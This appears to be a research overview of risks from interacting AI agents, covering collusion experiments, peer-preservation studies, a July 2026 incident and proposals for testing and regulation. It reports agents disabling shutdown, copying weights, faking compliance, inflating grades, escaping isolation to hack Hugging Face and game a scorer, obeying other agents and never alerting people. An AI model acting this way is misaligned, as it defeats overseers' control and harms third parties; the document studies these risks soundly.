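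A simpler version with two letters, M and Q, shows where a group's preference can come from. In the model the researchers examined most closely, agents showed no significant preference in their first or second exchange. Agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after matching their partner and switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match. These habits favour neither letter, because when an agent using M meets one using Q, both usually switch, so M gains one user and loses another.

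The preference appeared in the third exchange. After one history of two failed exchanges, agents chose M 84.8% of the time. When every M and Q in that history was swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. If agents had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been the same. Once M became slightly more common, agents that used it found a match more often and kept using it, which made it more common still.

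"Unbiased" here means only that the researchers found no significant preference in the first choice. A p-value of 0.100 doesn't rule out a preference too small for the test to detect, which the group could then amplify. But the difference in the third exchange is much too large for that to explain all of it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention. After all the agents had agreed on a letter, the researchers added some that always used the other one. The whole group switched once the number of these stubborn agents passed a threshold, but with fewer, it ended up using a mixture of the two letters. The threshold was lower when the agreed letter was one that groups seldom settled on. A test with too few stubborn agents would therefore have made the convention look stable.

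It doesn't matter which letter wins this game, but if the agents were choosing between two suppliers, a similar process could send nearly all of a company's orders to one supplier, even if no agent had preferred it at the start. The experiment doesn't show how likely this is in real work, where prices and quality would also affect the choice.

### A private channel for two

Nakamura and colleagues looked for collusion in teams whose members were supposed to cooperate. In one task, agents represent software engineers dividing up a list of jobs. They discuss the list, then each picks a job or skips its turn. The team scores more for completing many jobs, choosing urgent ones and matching jobs to the engineers' skills, and loses points if two agents pick the same job.

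In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In the test runs, the researchers chose two agents at random and gave them a private channel as well. They didn't suggest that the pair should collude, and they described the private channel the same way as the public one. They tested each of 19 models on the same ten sets of starting conditions, with and without the private channel.

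For each agent, the researchers calculated how many points it lost by not making its best available choice, holding the other agents' choices fixed. The pair's advantage was the other agents' average loss minus its own. If the others lost 5 points on average and the pair lost 2, the advantage was 3. GPT-5.4 separately scored the agents' messages from 0 (no collusion) to 5 (clear collusion).

The experiment found no reliable effect of the private channel on what the agents did. With the channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

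The messages did change, and their average collusion score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Three people also rated 36 of the conversations, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Even so, part of this increase may be ordinary teamwork. One version of the scale defines a score of 2 as mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation". In one example from a private channel, an agent tells the other which job it is claiming and suggests avoiding duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Their evidence about actions is therefore too weak to support their claim that most models show "a propensity to collude".

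The researchers did find an effect on actions in one model, GPT-4.1 mini, whose advantage rose by an average of 2.18 points across 50 paired runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat the result as exploratory because they chose this model for the large effect it showed in the first experiment.

Direct instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. The collusion score rose by at least one point for 15 models, compared with two models without the instruction. But some agents planned to collude and then chose jobs that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when allowed to choose first, because they overlooked better jobs that were still available.

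Someone who monitored only the agents' messages would mistake some failed plans for real harm, but monitoring only their actions could miss a plan that might work next time.

An agent's position in the group also affects how much harm it can do. In a hospital simulation, researchers told some agents to reduce the whole system's performance, even if they did worse themselves. Normal losses were between 0.04 and 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. When the saboteurs included the agent that distributed supplies, losses rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. When they controlled only hospital departments, losses were between 0.07 and 0.20. A model that seems harmless in a minor role could therefore do damage in a central one.

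### What does "emergent" mean here?

Researchers often call group behaviour like this emergent, but their definitions differ. Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if a group shows it and no member does when viewed alone. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) set a higher standard in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, requiring that nobody could deduce or explain the behaviour from what the individual parts do.

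The drivers' failure is emergent only in the weaker sense. Anyone who knew that one driver would move right and the other left could have predicted the blocked road, but nobody had tested the two together. The same is true of the imagined textbook sellers, because anyone could multiply their two pricing rules and see that the price will grow.

The letter game is harder to classify. An existing mathematical model of such games had predicted that groups would agree, and closely matched how the language-model groups reached agreement. But it gave every letter an equal chance of winning, so it didn't predict that some letters would win more often.

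Testing a single agent could have revealed part of the reason. With two letters and two past exchanges, there are only 16 possible histories, so a tester could have given each one to one agent and discovered the preference for M without running a group. With ten letters and five exchanges, there are ten billion possible histories, which is too many to test this way, and running the group is the practical way to find out which ones occur.

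Some group behaviour may be unpredictable even after extensive testing. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different result, so one run is a poor guide to the next. Research cited by Hammond and colleagues shows that simple learning programs can become chaotic when they interact, and that chaos can become the norm as their number grows. When Hammond and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems.

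Other results that look spontaneous come from instructions. Nakamura and colleagues told a pair of agents to put the pair's own reward first, and the agents then colluded mostly because they were following that instruction. The result still shows what the agents can do when given that aim, but it provides little evidence of how often they would adopt it themselves.

A website's design can also make agents appear to act as a group. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which language-model agents chose which of 48 news items to endorse, in a feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If many agents endorse the same item, an observer might conclude that they are copying each other. To test whether they were, the researchers shuffled the feed for each visit and varied whether agents could see how many endorsements an item already had.

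The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions in the feed, however popular the items far below appeared to be. Visible endorsements made a difference only among those first few items, and a large number had no more effect than a small one. On a site that showed everyone the same items at the top, agents could therefore converge on them without paying attention to each other. The full study is unpublished, so other researchers can't yet check the details.

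In February 2026, The Economist described the Moltbook network as full of introspection and threats. Critics argued that prompts or human involvement explained some of what looked like the agents' own behaviour. The question can't be settled from the posts alone, because a threatening post might come from an owner's instructions, a person posting as an agent, or an agent responding to others.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that observation can't separate such causes, so researchers have to change one condition at a time in a controlled copy of the environment. For example, if agents wrote just as many threats when they couldn't see each other's posts, interaction would not be the cause. But a person's post can still start a cascade, because agents that read it may act on it and pass it on.

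## Do copies of one model help one another without being told to?

Copies of a model sometimes help one another without being told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work alone shared discoveries, handed out jobs and in some cases gave up their own tasks for the group. It is less clear whether they did this because they were copies, since they also had a problem in common and may have been trained in teamwork.

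### A dilemma between two copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

Now let the players be two instances of one model with the same context, so that each cooperates with the same probability, p. Both cooperate with probability p², and both defect with probability (1 − p)². An instance gets 5 points by defecting against a cooperator with probability p(1 − p). On average, each instance can expect:

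3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This rises steadily from 1 point when p is 0 to 3 points when p is 1, so the copies do best if they always cooperate.

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players in a prisoner's dilemma who know they reason alike should cooperate. They will all reach the same conclusion, so two players will get either 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting. He called this reasoning superrationality. No two people reason exactly alike, but two copies of a model with the same context and an exactly repeatable computation can't choose differently.

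The usual reply is that one copy's choice does not change the other's. If the other copy cooperates with a fixed probability q, cooperating earns 3q points on average, while defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting earns 1 + q more points on average, whatever q is. Cooperation scores higher in the earlier formula only because that formula changes both copies' probabilities at once, which neither copy can do by itself.

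Hofstadter treats a choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, while the reply is based only on what the choice causes. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. A developer doesn't have to settle this, because training sets p for every copy at once. Both sides agree that a developer who wants the copies to score well together should train them to cooperate.

Hofstadter's argument gets weaker as the copies' contexts diverge. If an instance expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability m, then by his reasoning it can expect 3m points from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, from defecting. Cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, about 71%. Two forks of the date repair might easily pass that threshold, but two copies negotiating for a buyer and a seller might not, because they have different instructions and have read different messages. An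 instance also has to know that it is dealing with a copy, and it usually has to rely on what it has been told.

Copies face no dilemma if both want the highest total score, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 when the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 when the other defects. Two agents with this aim should cooperate even if they run on different models. Help between copies is therefore poor evidence of Hofstadter's reasoning unless their aims conflict.

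### Telling a model that it faces itself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round public goods game to test how models behave when they believe they are playing against themselves. In each round, every player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the players.

With two players, each point contributed to the pool returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the pair's combined total rises by 0.6. If both contribute everything, each finishes the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor finishes with 8 and the other with 18. Each round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although a player can also contribute only some of its points.

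The researchers told each model either that its opponent was "another AI agent" or that it was the same model, which they named. They also told the model to favour the group or to favour itself, or gave it neither instruction. In the first two studies, the claim that the opponent was the same model was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The table shows how a model's average contribution changed when it was told it was facing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

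| Model | First study, favour the group | First study, favour yourself | Second study, favour the group | Second study, favour yourself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the selfish models contributed 2 to 3 points more, as Hofstadter would have recommended. But the models told to favour the group contributed less, which his argument doesn't predict. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of defection. This explanation is a guess, because the models seldom mentioned in their written reasoning that they were facing themselves.

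For the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped asking the models for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's identity every round. The selfish models' extra generosity mostly disappeared, and two of them contributed less. The largest increase among selfish pairs fell from 3.3 points to 0.5, though Long and Teplica call the differences "slightly less pronounced". The reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Claude remarked on the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and took it as a growing emphasis on competition.

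Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. When told they were playing against themselves, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to favour the group and copies of Qwen3 instructed to act selfishly each contributed up to 2.5 points more per round. Copies of Llama 4 instructed to act selfishly contributed less, and GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

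In every game of the third study, the model played against a copy of itself, whatever the researchers told it about its opponent. The study therefore measured the effect of the opponent's label rather than the effect of shared weights. The researchers also never named a different model as the opponent, so some models may have been reacting to any named opponent rather than to their own name.

Older experiments suggest that shared weights are not enough for cooperation. Every group in Vallinder and Hughes's repeated game consisted of copies of one model, yet only the Claude groups cooperated reliably. Models may not even treat a copy as themselves, and those that Hao and Ho tested almost never did before further training.

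### Protecting another model

A model might help another agent without thinking of it as a copy. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks in which following instructions would get another AI agent shut down. In one task, a model had to grade the other agent's work, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the other agent's weights.

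All eight models sometimes acted to protect the peer. They gave it better marks than it deserved, disabled the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. They did this for peers with a record of being uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate was 99%. The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

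Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer. The models learned about their relationship with it from documents they read during the task. According to a later Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be showing "something resembling AI solidarity".

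*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, tested for solidarity among AIs by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protection for the human and for the AI, which counts against a special loyalty among AI systems. However, with 50 runs per condition, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for AI peers.

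The replication confirmed that models usually protect a peer more when the two have worked well together, but it matched the size of the effect less well. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also failed to reproduce their published Gemini results when they reran the model with the same setup, possibly because Google had altered the service.

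Some of the apparent protection may be incompetence. Among five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, the smaller ones generally showed more of it. For some behaviours, such as copying weights, the rate is the share of runs in which the model took the forbidden action, so a weak model that moves the wrong file by mistake counts as protecting its peer. Mistakes can't explain all of the results, though. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, according to an AI classifier.

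Training may also change how models protect one another without making them do it less often. The replication compared three training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The combined rate of the four behaviours barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. But weight copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for weight copying would have thought training had largely solved the problem.

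The replication does not show whether being copies matters, because it did not compare a peer that had the model's own weights with one from another developer.

### Twelve hundred agents find one another

The July 2026 incident was unplanned and involved far more agents than any of these experiments. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and on the messages the agents exchanged.

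OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way, so OpenAI unintentionally gave many agents an impossible task.

Some of the agents got around their isolation through a shared software service, set up a message board and worked together on ways to mislead the program that would score them. The main board started late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

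The agents looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of other attempts at the benchmark. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. About 700 took part in all.

The agents based much of this work on a shared mistake. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had got the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they already had.

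The attack wound down after 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model with different weights.

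Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. But these agents were not a random sample of copies. Most agents that found the board had been looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and these 533 had then stayed for hours. The great majority of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board.

### Duplicates, a coordinator and volunteers

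Some agents teamed up with others that had the same task, which they called "exact duplicates". About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget for continuing. The older agent compressed its notes into a file and passed them on, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. In this makeshift fork, the new agent inherited its predecessor's notes rather than its whole context.

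The newcomer became the board's most important coordinator before the attack. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Nobody had designed this arrangement, but it resembled Cursor's planners and workers.

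Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. The first request for ideas was little more than a program name, a bug number and a few abbreviated words. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could fill in the rest because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

Some agents took large risks for the group. The coordinator wanted agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might give the others useful information. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One recruit promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. After a recruiter told it that its own task was already lost and that the results could "save hundreds", it appears to have gone ahead.

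An agent with a large budget left also hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed the scorer would reject its work whatever it did.

That belief makes the sacrifices less remarkable. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing its task, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the experiment would lose 0.02 successes and add 0.3, so the agent should volunteer even if it cares only a tenth as much about another agent's success as about its own. To volunteer, an agent with a 50% chance would have to care more about another agent's success than about its own.

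At least one agent did make this sort of calculation and refused. It had invented one of the risky experiments and prepared to run it, but it estimated that the method would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

The agents also invented some of the same things independently. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that another group had started one about five hours earlier. Agents had also left messages through the same software service in June, but OpenAI erased those on 6 July when it replaced the service. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

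Agents also came up with personal mailboxes twice. On 9 July, one agent made a place where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent found the main list too crowded and made its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. Other agents took up the idea, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries.

Shared weights could explain why two agents with the same problem found the same solution. But mailboxes are a common idea, and two human programmers in a group might easily have each come up with them independently.

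### Ignored holds and mistaken identities

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it.

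But the rules often failed. One agent invited objections to a risky plan and went ahead after about 40 seconds of silence. Another asked everyone to wait but found that someone had overwritten its work anyway. A third noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold, but decided to keep obeying it.

The coordinator noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning, the same problem that had slowed Carlini's agents on the Linux kernel. False predictions also spread through the group. After two waves of unexplained restarts, one agent concluded that more would follow at similar intervals and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the next wave came much later.

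Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody intended. Others then began to use digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents had adopted them by the end of that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

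It is hard to tell how much the agents gained from this organisation. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

### The agent that declined

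One agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Another continued but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines because it considered this a serious ethical risk. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account the agents had broken into. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

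Few agents showed such restraint. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most of them joined anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent seems to have treated the others' behaviour as a reason to set its doubts aside.

No agent in the transcripts alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

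### What the investigators could check

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the investigators to read in six days, so they used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify events and write summaries. The investigators checked samples by hand, but this was hard because both the transcripts and the summaries were difficult to follow.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One played down an agent's deception of Hugging Face. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying because the other agents had approved it.

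Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They warned that its summaries may overstate how well the agents coordinated or how charitable their motives were.

The investigators estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all in tests that were easy to spot. More skilful changes might have escaped notice.

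OpenAI chose the period for the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases the rest. METR was not paid, but it received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which leaves a serious gap in explaining why the agents helped one another.

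### Why did they help?

So many agents looked for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't explain why an agent that found the board would spend its time on other agents' problems.

A common aim explains much more. A method that fooled the scorer would have worked for almost every agent, so helping the group was often the best way for an agent to reach its own goal. AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. They listed helping peers as a motive for only 21. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

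Some agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The analysts found that 25 of the 100 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. One volunteer for a risky experiment reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." These agents had no person to consult during their runs, and the messages on the board often read like orders from a manager.

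An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training caused the behaviour, the agents were doing what their developer had taught them in a setting where it did harm. The training could also explain why they obeyed requests so readily and kept inventing message boards. The investigators could not examine the training, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

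Even so, some of the help is hard to explain by self-interest. Agents shared discoveries that did not clearly help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Explicit trades of favours were rare. Some agents arranged to send information to the board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them. One described this as altruistic. Another noted that its task did not tell the agents to help each other, but added that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair.

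This suggests an inclination to help peers, though obedience or training in teamwork could produce the same actions. The agents' written reasoning can't show which explanation is right, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what caused its behaviour. Long and Teplica left their models' reasoning out of the core of their study partly for that reason.

There is little sign that the agents helped one another because they had the same weights. In the reasoning quoted in the report, the agents cite peers, fairness and the benefit to the group rather than Hofstadter's idea that copies will choose alike. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in. Similarity between agents may have mattered more by making terse messages easy to understand and by leading hundreds of agents to the same false belief about the scorer.

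Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agents solvable tasks, replacing orders on the board with plain information, or mixing in agents from another developer. They could also compare versions of the model with and without training in collaboration. They can't currently run these tests on the model behind most of the incident, because OpenAI has deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers.

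## How can large groups of agents be tested and regulated?

A company can test its own agents together before it gives them real work, and it can switch them off if they misbehave. It has far less control once its agents deal with someone else's. The options for testing and regulation therefore depend on who controls the agents as well as how many there are.

### One company's agents

Suppose a furniture maker uses three kinds of agent to buy timber. A planning agent estimates how much the factory needs, a buying agent negotiates with suppliers, and a contracts agent checks the terms and places the order. The company runs several copies of each agent at once.

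The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a method for analysing the risks of multi-agent systems in July 2025. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. It describes six ways such a group can fail even if each agent seems safe alone. The timber examples here are invented.

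| Failure mode | What could happen to the timber order |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | The planning agent adds a zero, and the others arrange storage and payment for ten times too much timber |
| Communication failures | The buying agent agrees to delivery "by Friday", and the contracts agent records the wrong Friday |
| Monoculture collapse | Every copy misreads the same unusual clause |
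| Conformity bias | A contracts agent drops a correct objection because the other copies approve the terms |
| Deficient theory of mind | The buying agent wrongly assumes that the contracts agent knows about a deposit |
| Mixed motives | The buying agent orders in bulk to get a low price, while the planning agent cancels orders to keep stock low |

Researchers don't understand language models well enough for any one test to settle whether a group is safe. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of evidence and exposing the organisation to possible harm only gradually. The furniture maker could do this in four stages:

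1. **Simulation.** The agents negotiate with invented suppliers. Testers plant the tenfold error and see how far it spreads.
2. **Past records.** The agents handle last year's purchases, and the company compares their choices with those of its human buyers. The old suppliers can't respond to new offers, though.
3. **Red teaming.** Testers try to make the system fail, for instance by posing as a supplier with misleading terms.
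4. **Limited deployment.** The agents place real orders of up to $500 each.

If the last stage covers 200 orders, the company can waste at most $100,000. A trial with no failures also puts a rough limit on the failure rate. If each order fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n orders is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all 200 orders succeed, the failure rate is therefore probably below 1.5%.

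That calculation assumes the orders are independent. If copies of one agent placed all 200 orders in the same week with the same supplier, the trial would be a poor guide to how the agents would perform with another supplier.

Reid and colleagues deliberately focus their method on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones and leave each organisation to judge how much damage a failure would do.

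### When the supplier has agents too

The Gradient Institute's second report, which the Australian government funded and published in August 2026, examines agents that operate across company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, for example when the furniture maker's agents deal only with one another. The organisation can read all their instructions, rerun a failed negotiation and stop the whole system.

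Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules. The furniture maker and its supplier might use a trading platform that records offers and can suspend agents. But the furniture maker can't inspect the instructions the supplier gives its agents, and the two companies want different prices. The supplier could also change its model after a joint test, which would make the results out of date.

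In an open environment, no single authority oversees every participant. A buying agent might, for example, find an unknown sawmill online and negotiate with it by email. Failures there can involve whole populations of agents. If thousands of buying agents read the same rumour of a timber shortage and order early, their orders could cause the shortage.

A company can respond to an open environment by limiting what its agents may do. The furniture maker could let its buying agent request quotes only from approved suppliers and only on a standard form. That would remove many risks, but it would also prevent the agent from finding a cheaper sawmill that hasn't been approved.

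For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, and they point out risks that no existing organisation can deal with. They don't recommend particular policies, but they warn that some ways of overseeing agents depend on features of today's models that may not last.

### Testing groups and auditing populations

A group test starts with a few agents and adds more until the group approaches the size of the planned deployment. Testers can track how errors, spending and messages per agent change as the group grows. If trouble begins between 50 and 100 agents, they can test sizes in between to find the threshold.

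A test with ten agents may be too small for errors to spread faster than the agents correct them. But large tests are expensive because testers have to repeat them. The agents in a run influence one another, so a run with 1,000 agents counts as one observation of the group, not 1,000. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 runs without a failure to show that a group probably fails in fewer than 1% of runs. At $2 per agent per run, 300 runs cost $6,000 for groups of ten and $600,000 for groups of 1,000.

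Group tests can't reveal a problem that appears only in groups larger than those tested, or one that depends on an agent run by someone else. The developer also has to realise that it is running a group. In July 2026, OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, so it had no obvious reason to test 1,200 of them together.

To audit a population of agents, an auditor gives the same test contracts to agents from many companies and looks for shared mistakes. Suppose each agent misreads 5% of the contracts. If their errors were independent, two agents would both misread 0.25% of the contracts on average. If the auditor finds a rate of 2% instead, the correlation is about 0.37, and by the earlier formula 200 such agents are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

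No single company can run this audit, because each has access only to its own agents. A trading platform, an industry body or a regulator would have to do it. The audit could reveal that supposedly different products share a weakness. It would miss failures that arise only when agents interact, and mistakes that the test contracts don't trigger.

### Checks, identifiers and limits

Before the furniture maker commits to an order, an ordinary program can compare the price, quantity and supplier with the company's rules. This central check would stop the tenfold order whichever agent caused it. But the program also has to add up the orders, because 40 copies could each place a permitted $10,000 order and together spend $400,000 from a $250,000 budget.

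A check on results also misses harm that happens in the conversation between agents. If the buying agent reveals the most that the company would pay, the final contract may show only a disappointing price. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant benchmarks. In AgentLeak, which tests groups of agents with private data, audits of the final outputs alone missed 41.7% of privacy violations. In MAGPIE, where agents must cooperate without disclosing secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information despite explicit instructions not to, and GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1%.

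Putting another agent in charge does not in itself add an independent check. In one study that Li and colleagues review, attacks on a code-safety benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central orchestrator.

Identifiers help people find out whose agent did what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including identifiers for individual agents and ways to tie an agent to a person or company. With these, the sawmill could confirm that an offer comes from the furniture maker, or discover that 40 apparent customers are all agents of one buyer.

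An identifier doesn't show that an agent is competent or honest. It is also of little use if a company can create as many identities as it likes, or if other agents don't check it. In the July incident, at least one agent failed to check a signed message. Whoever keeps a register of agents may also learn a lot about the companies' business.

Caps on spending and on the number of agents limit the damage when other measures fail. If a furniture maker runs 40 buying agents and each can spend only $500 a day, the company can lose no more than $20,000 before someone reviews the day's orders. A cap on the number of agents also limits how many can read and repeat a faulty message.

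The number of agents is a crude measure of what they can do, since one fast copy may get through more work than several slow ones. Limiting the number of agents each company runs also doesn't limit the total. If 1,000 companies each stay within a limit of 100 agents, 100,000 agents may still interact in the same market.

Incident reporting comes after the harm, but it can connect events that look unrelated. A furniture maker that receives a strange quote may blame its own agent. If 30 buyers report similar quotes from the same sawmill, the fault is more likely to be on the sawmill's side. Reporting depends on people noticing a problem and being willing to admit it. They can't rely on agents to report themselves, since none of the agents in the July transcripts alerted a person.

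### What existing benchmarks cover

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine deal mainly with multi-agent risks, the largest category in the review. They cover collusion, fraud, leaks of private information, and attacks in which one compromised agent manipulates others.

The benchmarks cover less than their number suggests. All nine run agents in isolated test environments with a limited set of tools. Six measure safety but not whether the agents still do useful work. None tests how a failure cascades from agent to agent, or what happens when agents coordinate over a long period in real use. In the July incident, hundreds of agents coordinated for days.

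Some results are encouraging within these limits. ColludeBench looks for secret cooperation in markets, auctions and other settings. Across 600 runs, its combined tests detected all the collusion with no false alarms. In the runs with collusion, the buyers' total gain from trading fell from 79.3 to zero, so a trading platform would have good reason to use such a detector. But the benchmark can't show how well the detector would work on forms of collusion its designer hadn't thought of.

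A model's score on one benchmark may also be a poor guide to its score on another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 (p = 0.94) on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The benchmarks test different risks, so some disagreement is reasonable, and none focuses on groups of agents. Still, the furniture maker couldn't safely choose a model for its buying agents from a single safety ranking.

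### How experts rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

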